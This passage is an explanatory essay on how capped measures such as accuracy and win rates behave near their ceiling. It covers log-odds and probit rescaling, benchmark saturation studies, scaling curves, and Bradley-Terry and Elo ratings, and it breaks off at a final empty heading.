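# Capped scores and uncapped ability: rescaling accuracy, win rates and other measures near their ceiling

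## What a capped score measures and why it stops rising

A capped score is a score with a fixed maximum, such as 100 percent. Examination marks and win rates in sports leagues are capped scores. People who compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems also mostly use capped scores, either accuracy (the share of questions a system answers correctly) or a pass rate (the share of tasks it completes). Each question or task is called an item. A benchmark is a standard collection of items for AI systems, together with a rule for marking the answers.

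When test-takers get good enough, their scores bunch up near the maximum and stop rising, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. If a researcher gives half of a class of fluent readers an extra reading course and then tests everybody on easy passages, both halves will score close to full marks, and the course will look useless even if it worked very well. Similarly, when successive versions of an AI system all score 98 or 99 percent, progress may have stopped, or the test may be too easy to show further improvement. A test is saturated when it no longer separates the strongest systems because nearly all of them score near its top.

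### Score, ability and value

A score records how a test-taker did on one set of items. Ability is how well the test-taker does that kind of task in general, including on items that weren't on the test, and it is what the examiner wants to learn about. The practical value of that ability is a separate matter, which depends on who needs the task done and how much a mistake would harm them.

Two clerks copy prescriptions for a hospital. On a test of 100 prescriptions, one gets 98 right and the other gets all 100. This two-point gap doesn't show how far apart they are in ability, because a clerk who errs once in 200 prescriptions and one who errs once in 20,000 can both easily copy 100 without a mistake. The hospital needs a second reader to check every line the weaker clerk copies, but might not need one for a clerk who errs once in 20,000, so most of what it would pay for lies in the last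 two points of the scale. In other work, much lower accuracy is already valuable. A geologist who strikes ore at only one site in ten can make a mining company rich.

The higher scorer of the two is probably more capable, and the more capable one is probably more useful, but the score doesn't show how much more capable or useful it is.

### Four reasons for a plateau

The most common reason a capped score stops rising is probably that the items are too easy for the systems being compared. If a hundred mathematicians took a times-table test, almost all of them would get full marks, from the newest lecturer to the Fields medallist. Anyone who scored 98 would most likely have been distracted. Harder items would spread the scores out again.

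A score can also stop rising because the answer key is wrong on the items still marked incorrect. If a pub quiz's answer sheet names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a team that writes Canberra loses the point. A team can get full marks only by giving the same wrong answer, so competent teams level off slightly below 100 percent, and a higher score is, if anything, a bad sign.

Sometimes a score stops rising because performance is already the best possible. Two players of noughts and crosses who make no mistakes draw every game, and further study can't change that. If a draw counts as half a point, both stay at 50 percent. So ability can be saturated, meaning that performance is at or provably near the best possible, without the score being near the top of the scale.

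A score can also stop rising because the metric has a cap by definition. A ferry company whose boats always arrive on time has a punctuality of 100 percent. If it buys faster boats and cuts the crossing from sixty minutes to forty but keeps the old timetable, its punctuality is still 100 percent. Showing the improvement requires a different measure, such as the crossing time in minutes.

These reasons often act together, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart. If the best systems have been stuck at 97 on a 100-item test for a year, the missing points might be three hard items that a better system will solve, three mistakes in the answer key, or a mixture that includes a question nobody could answer from the information given. The headroom, or improvement still possible, is three points of score in each case, but in ability it could be very large or zero. The cap also forces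 gains in points to shrink near the top, whatever happens to ability, because a system at 50 percent has 50 points left to gain and a system at 98 percent has two.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether shrinking gains amount to a slowdown depends on what kind of scale the score is. The usual vocabulary comes from psychology. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale only the order means anything, so any change that preserves the order is harmless. The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, is of this kind: nothing guarantees that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. On a ratio scale the zero is real as well, and only there does it make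 sense to call one thing twice another. (Stevens had a fourth kind, the nominal scale, which uses numbers as labels, like those on football shirts.)

Celsius is an interval scale, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns against thinking that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit, the two readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the hotter object is only about 10 percent hotter. Equal differences, however, remain equal after conversion. The steps from 20 to 30 and from 50 to 60 degrees Celsius are both 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

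A test score is on a ratio scale when it counts right answers, since 80 correct answers are twice 40, but it is on a much weaker scale when it measures ability. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which adapts a table that Stevens published in 1959, lists raw scores among the ordinal scales, with mineral hardness and street numbers. Stevens also offered a check: if a scale still does its job after all its values are squared, it is not an interval scale. Examination marks used to award prizes are not an interval scale by this check, because the same people would win if every mark were squared. Stevens still accepted that psychologists often get fruitful results by averaging ordinal scores, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal.

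Whether progress appears to be slowing can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a system scores 50, 75, 90 and 96.4 percent in four successive years. The gains are 25, 15 and 6.4 points, which looks like a marked slowdown. But the average number of items attempted per mistake rises from 2 to 4, then 10, then about 28, and those gains are growing. On the log-odds scale, a common way of stretching percentages so that they have no upper limit, the same results rise in equal steps. All three measures rank the years identically, so the ranking alone gives no basis for choosing between slowdown, steady progress and acceleration. To say that progress is slowing, one has to know or assume which steps are equal.

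Calling one system "twice as good" as another also requires a scale with a true zero, where zero means no ability. A test score of zero doesn't mean that, since a child who gets every long-division problem wrong may still add well. A system that scores 80 percent has twice as many right answers as one that scores 40 percent, but a third as many wrong ones, and there is no clear reason to treat either ratio as the ratio of their abilities.

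A measure that only ranks things can sometimes be developed into one that also measures the differences between them. Early instruments called thermoscopes showed only that one thing was hotter than another, and thermometers later showed by how much. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) argues that the distinction became possible through Joseph Black's work around 1760, and proposes the history of temperature as a model for thinking about mental attributes. If that is right, finer marks on the glass were not enough to make temperature a quantity, and longer tests alone would probably not make ability one.

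### Saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how common plateaus are among 60 benchmarks for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. They selected text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports published by large developers between January 2022 and November 2025, then added others, some from widely cited papers and some to fill gaps. For each benchmark they looked at 14 properties that might be related to saturation, including its age, the number of items, the languages, who wrote the items, the form of the answers, whether the test was public, and whether anyone had documented defects in it.

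Their definition of saturation requires that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and score near the benchmark's ceiling. If the models are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, the term is stagnation. The definition doesn't include human performance, since models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

To put a number on this, they took the scores of the best five models on each benchmark and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the noise in the scores. For a score s on a test of n items, they estimated the noise as a standard error, which is roughly the amount by which the score would vary if the same model sat other tests of the same kind and length:

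SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

This formula uses √n where the textbook formula uses n, so that a few benchmarks with enormous numbers of items don't dominate the results. The standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. R is the gap divided by that standard error, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index equals 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error.

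For example, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2 percent and the fifth-best scored 98.2 percent. The gap is 0.010 and its standard error is 0.034, so R is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. By that measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

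The figure of nearly half deserves some caution because it depends on the square root. With the ordinary formula, the MATH-500 gap has a standard error of about 0.007, R rises to 1.4 and the index drops to 0.14, which is low by the study's own bands. Across all 60 benchmarks, only 18 percent stayed in the same band after this change, and 48 percent did when the comparison used the top three models instead of the top five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation was much more stable, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The study is therefore decent evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence of how many are saturated.

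The index also leaves out half of the definition. It takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't show whether that score is near 100 percent. LiveBench, a benchmark that its makers update regularly to keep its questions out of training data, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues read that case as stagnation rather than saturation, and they concede that the two are often hard to tell apart. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the index was only 0.22, and 11.4 points separated the first model from the fifth. Even that gap is only 1.23 of their enlarged standard errors, below the 1.96 that they give as an example of a threshold for telling models apart.

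In their joint statistical model, two properties were associated with saturation, the benchmark's age and its number of items. The raw trend with age is modest and not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, against 54.5 percent of those older than five years. The number of young benchmarks that were already saturated is more striking than the trend. The effect of size is partly built into the method, since n appears in the formula and a longer test gets a lower index for the same gap in scores. Longer tests are still worth writing because they do resolve finer differences.

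Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no detectable difference. The 31 benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as the 28 with a closed set of options, and the similar group sizes make this a fair comparison. Items written to a template did not differ reliably from freely worded ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may fully explain the difference. Popularity, measured by citations, was no longer associated with saturation once the analysis took age into account. Perhaps most surprisingly, private test sets, whose items the makers keep secret, saturated like public ones. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle whether secrecy helps.

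Among benchmarks of similar age, those that experts had written or selected were the least saturated. Akhtar and colleagues name BIG-Bench Hard and the puzzle collection ARC-AGI as examples that had lasted. But by July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had verified a score of 97.5 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI, as it reports in *Claude Opus 5*.

Forty of the benchmarks had documented defects, such as wrong answers in the key and test items that had leaked into training data. They were more saturated than the 20 without documented defects, but they were also older, with an average age of 51.5 months compared with 30.9. Models may exploit the defects, or older benchmarks may have been less well made. People may also look for errors in a test only once scores on it are high.

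## Converting accuracy into odds and log-odds

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a system gets a share p of the items on a test right, then

odds = p / (1 − p)

At 90 percent accuracy the system gets nine items right for every one it gets wrong, so its odds are 9. Odds have no upper limit, because the share of failures can go on shrinking towards zero. The scale is lopsided, though, since every accuracy below 50 percent falls between 0 and 1. Taking the natural logarithm makes it symmetrical. The result is the log-odds, or logit:

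logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

On this scale, 50 percent is 0, 90 percent is 2.20 and 10 percent is −2.20. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts a logit x back into an accuracy. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0 and 100 percent.

| Accuracy | Failures in 10,000 | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 4.60 |
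| 99.9% | 10 | 999 | 6.91 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 9,999 | 9.21 |

*Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how language models cope with growing loads, explains that adding Δ to the logit, or log-odds, multiplies the odds by e^Δ. Equal steps in log-odds therefore multiply the odds by the same factor. The scores of 50, 75, 90 and 96.4 percent in the earlier example correspond to odds of 1, 3, 9 and 27. The odds triple every year, so the log-odds rise by ln 3, or about 1.10, each year. Three more years at this rate would bring the system to 98.8, 99.6 and 99.9 percent. A graph of the percentages would look almost flat by the last year, when the gain is about a quarter of a point, but a graph of the log-odds would be a straight line.

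Converting accuracy into log-odds doesn't remove every plateau. Scores of 96.0, 96.2 and 96.3 percent become log-odds of 3.18, 3.23 and 3.26, which are still levelling off.

The log-odds of a whole test also differ from the average of the log-odds of its items. Suppose a system has a 99 percent chance of success on each of half the items and a 50 percent chance on each of the rest. Its accuracy is 74.5 percent, a logit of 1.07. If a better version gains one logit on every item, accuracy rises to 86.4 percent, a logit of 1.85, so the logit for the whole test rises by only 0.77. For this reason, *Instruction Capacity* warns against comparing coefficients for individual requests with coefficients for the overall share of successes.

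### Probits and the logarithm of the error rate

Log-odds are one of several scales that remove the ceiling. Another is the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution. Suppose a system's performance varies from item to item according to a normal distribution, and the system succeeds whenever its performance exceeds some threshold. The probit of its accuracy is how many standard deviations its average performance is above the threshold. An accuracy of 50 percent has a probit of 0, and 97.7 percent has a probit of 2. Each increase of one probit shifts the whole distribution up by one standard deviation.

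A third option is to use only the error rate and take its negative logarithm, −ln(1 − p). Equal steps on this scale are equal proportional cuts in the error rate, so going from 40 percent to 20 percent counts the same as going from 0.4 percent to 0.2 percent.

| Improvement | Percentage points | Log-odds | Probits | Log of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 40 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.61 |
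| 90% to 99% | 9 | 2.40 | 1.04 | 2.30 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 2.31 | 0.76 | 2.30 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.09 | 2.30 | 0.63 | 2.30 |

When p is close to 1, the odds are roughly 1/(1 − p), so log-odds and log error are nearly the same. They differ for weak systems. An improvement from 10 to 50 percent is 2.20 in log-odds, as large as the improvement from 50 to 90 percent, but only 0.59 in log error, because the failure rate falls from 90 to 50 percent.

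Probits differ most from log-odds near the top of the accuracy range. A system that cuts its failures tenfold every year makes steady progress in log error and almost steady progress in log-odds, but its progress in probits slows. To keep rising by 1.28 probits a year from 50 percent, it would have to score 90, then 99.5, then 99.994 percent, cutting its failures by factors of 5, 19 and 86. Between 10 and 90 percent, one logit is about 0.6 probits, so graphs on the two scales look almost the same. Results from the middle of the range therefore can't show which scale to use near the top, where the choice matters.

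### Sampling error near the top

The ordinary standard error of an accuracy on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). To find the standard error in log-odds, one multiplies this by the slope of the logit curve, which is 1/(p(1 − p)). That gives

SE(logit) = 1 / √( n p (1 − p) )

On a 500-item test, a score of 50 percent has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, or 0.09 in log-odds. At 98 percent, the standard error falls to 0.6 points but rises to 0.32 in log-odds, more than three times its value at 50 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval around the 98 percent score runs from 3.27 to 4.52 in log-odds, which corresponds to odds between 26 and 92, or accuracy between about 96.3 and 98.9 percent.

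Near the top, n p (1 − p) is roughly the number of failures, which limits the precision of the log-odds estimate. (Psychometricians call n p (1 − p) the test information.) A system at 98 percent makes only ten mistakes on 500 items, and the other 490 answers add very little. Its log-odds would need about 6,400 items to be measured as precisely as 500 items measure those of a system at 50 percent. At 99.9 percent, it would take about 125,000.

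Changing the scale doesn't make two systems easier to tell apart, because the evidence is the same. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the first and fifth models on MATH-500 made four and nine mistakes, a one-point gap in accuracy that equals 1.4 ordinary standard errors. The gap looks larger in log-odds, at 4.82 against 4.00, but the standard error grows with it and the ratio is still about 1.4.

### Perfect scores

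A system that gets everything right has odds of n to 0, and its log-odds are infinite. Nobody believes that 20 correct answers out of 20 prove infinite ability, so analysts need some other number to enter. The usual repair is to add half a count to the successes and half a count to the failures. With k right answers out of n,

adjusted logit = ln( (k + ½) / (n − k + ½) )

This correction barely changes the log-odds for 490 out of 500, which move from 3.89 to 3.84. It gives 6.91 for 500 out of 500 and 3.71 for 20 out of 20. Both systems answered every question correctly, so these two values differ only because one test is longer, and a chart that plots them as measured abilities would mislead.

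*ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether language models help beyond what the user asked for, uses a similar correction called Laplace smoothing because several small models had scores at the extremes in one of its stages. Laplace smoothing usually adds one to both the correct and incorrect counts, which would give 500 out of 500 a log-odds of 6.22.

Both corrections assume a prior, which is a belief about the accuracy before seeing the results. Adding a whole count matches a prior that treats every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Adding a half matches one that puts more weight on accuracies near 0 and 100 percent. After 500 right answers in a row, the first prior gives an expected failure rate of one in 502, and the second gives one in 1,002. This factor of two comes entirely from the choice of prior. If there are good records of similar systems, a prior based on those would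 be easier to defend than either.

When a system gets every item right, one can report a lower bound on its log-odds instead of a single estimate. A system with accuracy p gets all n items right with probability pⁿ, so setting pⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the lowest accuracy that still has a 5 percent chance of a perfect run. For 20 items that accuracy is 86 percent, or a logit of 1.82. For 500 items it is 99.4 percent, so one can report with 95 percent confidence that the log-odds are at least 5.11. A bound is less convenient than a point on a chart for comparing systems, but it reflects the fact that a perfect score sets no upper limit on the log-odds. Like the standard error, the bound assumes that the items are independent and resemble the ones the system will meet later.

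### Guessing floors and faulty items

The plain logit formula treats 0 and 100 percent as the true limits. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that knows nothing scores about 25 percent by guessing, so the useful range starts there. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) derives the adjustment from a model in which the score is a floor c plus an S-shaped share s of the remaining distance to 100 percent. The part of the score above the floor is then (1 − c)s, and the part still missing is (1 − c)(1 − s). Dividing one by the other cancels 1 − c and leaves the odds:

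s / (1 − s) = (p − c) / (1 − p)

With four options, a score of 40 percent has a plain logit of −0.41 and an adjusted logit of −1.39. The correction matters much less when comparing strong systems, because it lowers all their logits by about 0.29. At 98 percent, for example, the logit falls from 3.89 to 3.60.

The ceiling matters far more. Faulty items lower the highest score a competent system can reach to some number d below 100 percent. The adjusted log-odds are then

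ln( (p − c) / (d − p) )

If there is no guessing, a raw score of 95 percent has odds of 19 to 1 and a logit of 2.94 when the maximum is 100 percent, but odds of 95 to 1 and a logit of 4.55 when the maximum is 96. The maximum has a proportionally larger effect on further gains. Going from 95 to 95.5 percent adds 0.11 to the log-odds under the higher ceiling and 0.70 under the lower one. If the true maximum were 94 percent, a score of 95 would have no logit, because the odds would be negative and one can't take the logarithm of a negative number.

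So someone who plots log-odds for accuracies near the ceiling needs to know the rate of faulty items to within a fraction of a percentage point. Otherwise, the apparent speed of progress depends largely on a guess at that rate.

### Accuracy against computing power

If log-odds rise linearly with some quantity, accuracy plotted against that quantity forms an S-shaped curve. Researchers have fitted many such curves to language model scores, usually against the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) was an early attempt to predict scores this way. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) instead fits separate curves to easy and hard questions, using a graded score, then converts the average trend into accuracy.

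Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used the plain straight-line version in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They corrected the scores for guessing, then regressed the log-odds on the logarithm of compute, the release period and the developer. Ten times more compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. That would raise a corrected score of 50 percent to about 69, 90 to about 95, or 98 to about 99.1.

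They also used log-odds to divide up the improvement from Llama 2 70B, at 30.2 percent, to GPT-4.5, at 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute accounts for 2.9, shared technical progress for 0.7 and differences between the companies for 0.3, while model-specific factors subtract 1.3. These contributions add up only in log-odds. In percentage points, each factor's contribution would depend on the order in which the factors were counted. The division is rough because the compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates.

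The line may also not be straight. When Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median compute, ten times more compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the lower half and only 0.47 in the upper half. Returns may really diminish, MMLU-Pro may have a ceiling below 100 percent, or errors in the compute estimates may be flattening the slope. The regression can't separate these explanations. Lopsided versions of the S-curve gave very similar overall results, but the data were too limited to estimate the curve's shape together with its other parameters.

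Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gave the curve an adjustable floor and ceiling. They gathered existing scores for about 5,000 models on six benchmarks and tested more than 2,000 further models themselves. With z for the base-10 logarithm of compute, their curve is

score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

where y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L the ceiling. They wanted to know what a developer could reasonably hope to reach after the further training that turns a raw model into a finished product. So they fitted the 98th percentile, the score that only 2 percent of models with the same compute exceed. The average would include many poor efforts, and a single freak can set the maximum. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 83 percent on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, when the next-best model on the same base scored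 36. Its name begins with "Benchmaxx", though Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate how it got the score.

To test the curves, they divided the models on the public leaderboard into four periods, fitted the curves to each period and checked the fit on the next. Ideally, 98 percent of the newer models would fall on or below the curve. The S-curve missed that target by 2.2 percentage points on average, a more flexible rising curve by 2.4, a step function by 2.8 and a flat line that ignored compute by 3.6. This is decent support for a curve that rises and levels off, but fairly weak support for the logistic formula in particular, since the flexible curve did almost as well.

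For four of the six benchmarks, the curve hardly moved between periods, but on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, later models scored above it. In a separate statistical model of the log-odds by size and date, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 3 to 94 percent on those problems, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. These are gains of 6.2 and 1.8 in log-odds. The early limit for small models was therefore a poor guide to what small models could eventually do in mathematics.

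The same study used log-odds to look for leaked test questions. If scores on two mathematics tests both follow S-curves as compute increases, plotting their log-odds against each other should give a roughly straight line. Leaked questions from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, would push models released after the competition above the line. Across 90 models, the upward shift was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so modest leakage remains possible.

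A fitted ceiling can also depend on which scale one assumes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tracked the pass rate R of a model on 1,000 mathematics problems while they trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Their curve, with starting pass rate R₀, ceiling A and compute C, rearranges into the adjusted log-odds from above:

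ln( (R − R₀) / (A − R) ) = B ln( C / C_mid )

B sets the steepness, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The alternative formula was a power law, R = A − D/C^B, in which the logarithm of the remaining distance to the ceiling falls in a straight line, much like the log-error scale. Khatri and colleagues fitted both formulas to a long training run between 1,500 and 50,000 processor-hours, then continued the run to 100,000. The fitted ceiling was 100 percent for the power law and 64.5 percent for the S-curve. The run levelled off near 65 percent. Leaving out the points before 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74 percent but did not change the S-curve's. The comparison was slightly uneven because the search for the S-curve's ceiling covered only 45 to 80 percent and couldn't have returned 100, but 64.5 is well inside that range.

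Khatri and colleagues show algebraically that the two formulas become the same at high compute. The formulas gave different ceilings because they treat the early part of the run differently. The ceiling also wasn't fixed by the problems alone. In a separate comparison, using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 percent.

The S-curve worked well on that run but may not on others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared it with a log-linear law, under which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points and there is no ceiling. They justified both theoretically as local approximations, and found that how well the fitted curves predicted later performance varied with the training data and the subject of the test. A short stretch in the middle of an S-curve is almost straight, so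 early results can fit both laws well without showing how high the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

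## Converting wins into ratings: the Bradley-Terry model and Elo

Like accuracy, win rate gives only a rough estimate of log-odds when it is near 100 percent, because losses are rare. But in a game, a player who has become too strong for one opponent can play a stronger one, and a rating system combines all the results on one scale.

### The Bradley-Terry rule

The Bradley-Terry model gives every player a positive number called strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

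P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

so the odds are simply a to b. A player of strength 6 beats a player of strength 2 in three games out of four. Only ratios matter, so multiplying everybody's strength by ten changes nothing. Ernst Zermelo described the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

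I. J. Good's 1955 derivation, one of many that Hamilton and colleagues collect, probably shows most clearly what the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Good required odds to multiply, so if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. Any player can then serve as a reference, and each player's strength is their odds of beating that reference. If A and C have strengths a and c, A's odds of beating C are A's odds of beating the reference times the reference's odds of beating C, which is a × 1/c, or a/c. This is the Bradley-Terry rule, so the model is as accurate as the assumption that odds multiply.

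An Elo rating is the logarithm of strength in different units:

R = 400 log₁₀(strength) + constant

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system for American chess, which adopted it in 1960. With the factor of 400, a rating difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. A difference of 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, and one logit is about 174 points.

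| Rating gap | Odds | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The usual rule for updating ratings after each game adds K × (result − expected result) to a player's rating, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K is a constant such as 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player who is 400 points ahead gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 29 for a loss. Alternatively, one can find the ratings that best fit all the games together.

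### Rating players through a chain of opponents

Suppose A beats B in 100 of 110 games, B beats C in 100 of 110, and C beats D in 100 of 110. The stronger player's odds are 10 to 1 in each pairing. If D's rating is 0, then C is at 400, B at 800 and A at 1,200, and the model gives A odds of 1,000 to 1 against D.

Over 110 games against D, A would have about a 90 percent chance of winning them all, and B about a one in three chance. Results against D alone would barely separate A from B, even though A beats B ten times out of eleven.

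Each step, with 100 wins out of 110, has a standard error from sampling of 0.33 logits, or 58 Elo points, by the log-odds formula in the previous section. The 1,200-point gap between A and D spans three steps, so its standard error is about 100 points. A 95 percent interval for A's odds against D runs from roughly 320 to 1 up to 3,100 to 1. That is wide, but direct play between A and D would need about 3,000 games to match this precision, while the chain took 330.

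Systematic errors add up along a chain of rating gaps, rather than partly cancelling as random errors do. If strong players relax against opponents they expect to beat, and this takes 50 points off every gap, the total across three gaps will be 150 points too low.

The odds implied by a chain also depend on the link function, the assumed curve that turns a gap in ability into a chance of winning. Elo's tables used the normal curve, which means adding probits instead of logits. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two versions usually give very similar fits. Over a long chain, however, their predictions diverge. Three steps of 10 to 1 give odds of 1,000 to 1 with logits and about 32,000 to 1 with probits. The chain was meant to avoid direct games between A and D, but finding out which figure is right would take thousands of them.

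If player A had never lost, the best-fitting strength for A would be infinite, like the log-odds of a perfect test score. Ratings are finite only if, for every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other.

### Computing power and win rates in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Elo ratings to study how playing strength in the game Hex grows with computing power. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombus-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. There are no draws. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each.

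Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of these networks during training and had them play about 700 million games, 1,024 per pairing, with colours split equally. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so he assigned zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at these board sizes.

For each amount of training compute, Jones then took the highest rating that any network had reached. A plot of this best rating against the logarithm of compute starts flat, at the level of random play, then climbs in a straight line and levels off at zero, where play is perfect. The Elo formula has no maximum rating, but a game can have one. On the straight part, ten times more compute adds about 500 points. Jones says that a player with twice as much compute as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time, but the fitted slope implies about 150 points per doubling, or a win rate of 70 percent.

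A toy model that Jones credits to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives almost the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability 200/300. This is the Bradley-Terry rule with compute as strength. Jones suggests that a network may have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the player that picks the better strategy wins, but he says his evidence only lets him treat the match as a coincidence. The match is also approximate, since a slope of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute means that strength grew as compute to the power 1.25. A player with ten times the compute then has odds of about 18 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 in the toy model.

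Neumann and Gros found the same kind of straight line in two more games, Connect Four and Pentago, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains, a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of compute is a power law in Bradley-Terry strength. The returns to compute in Hex increase slightly when measured in strength, although they seem to diminish steeply in Elo, where each further 500 points takes ten times as much compute as the last.

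### Strength or its logarithm

The philosopher Toby Ord argues, in a reply to the online post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, that strength is the real quantity and Elo an inferior way of writing it. The post treats a task's length as its strength. Ord imagines each player putting tickets into a hat, with one ticket drawn at random to decide the winner. A player's ability is their number of tickets, and the odds are the ratio of the two players' numbers. Elo takes the base-10 logarithm of a player's number, multiplies it by 400 and adds a constant, to match an older chess scale. On this view, a program that gains 100 Elo points a year is improving exponentially, because its strength multiplies by 1.78 every year.

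Other people think Elo differences track skill better. A chess player might gain 200 points by studying endgames and then another 200 by studying openings. The two courses raised the player's Elo equally, but strength went from 1 to 3.2 and then to 10, so the openings course added three times as much strength as the endgames course. If the player had taken the courses in the other order, the endgames course would have added more. It seems odd for a course's value to depend so heavily on when the player took it.

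Strength also depends on what counts as one contest. A player who wins two games out of three has odds of 2 to 1 in a single game but about 2.9 to 1 in a best-of-three match, so the same player is "twice as strong" or "nearly three times as strong" as the opponent depending on the tournament rules. Elo gaps change too, but more uniformly. Best-of-three matches stretch a gap of 120 points by about 52 percent and a gap of 400 by about 62 percent, which is close to a change of units.

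Game results can't show whether strength or Elo is the better measure of ability, since both scales predict the same win rates. In Stevens's terms, strength is a ratio scale and Elo an interval scale, but zero strength only means never winning, which isn't obviously the same as having no skill. The case for strength is better when it comes from something countable, like the random draws in the toy model, because a player then needs twice as many draws to be twice as strong. Without such a mechanism, Elo differences are probably the safer measure of how far apart two players are.

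The choice of measure can reverse a forecast. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so each one's effective compute grows exponentially, but at different rates. The paper proves that on any measure with an upper bound, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero. On an unbounded measure that grows smoothly enough, the gap shrinks to zero only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Elo in Hex-like games rises faster than that, with the logarithm of compute, so the gap in Elo does not shrink to zero.

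Suppose that tenfold compute adds 500 Elo points, as in Hex but without a limit at perfect play, and that both developers' programs start level with a fixed opponent. After two years the cheap program has gained 500 points and the expensive one 1,000. They beat the fixed opponent 94.7 and 99.7 percent of the time, a gap of five percentage points. After four years they have gained 1,000 and 2,000 points, and the gap in win rate has shrunk to 0.3 percentage points. But the Elo gap has doubled from 500 to 1,000 points. When the two programs play each other, the expensive one wins 99.7 percent of games, up from 94.7 percent after two years.

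Either program will soon be good enough for someone who only needs to beat the fixed opponent. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion. But someone who has to beat the other developer will see the gap widen every year. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that we have to decide what we value before choosing a scale, which seems right to me for forecasts of who catches up.

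### When odds don't multiply

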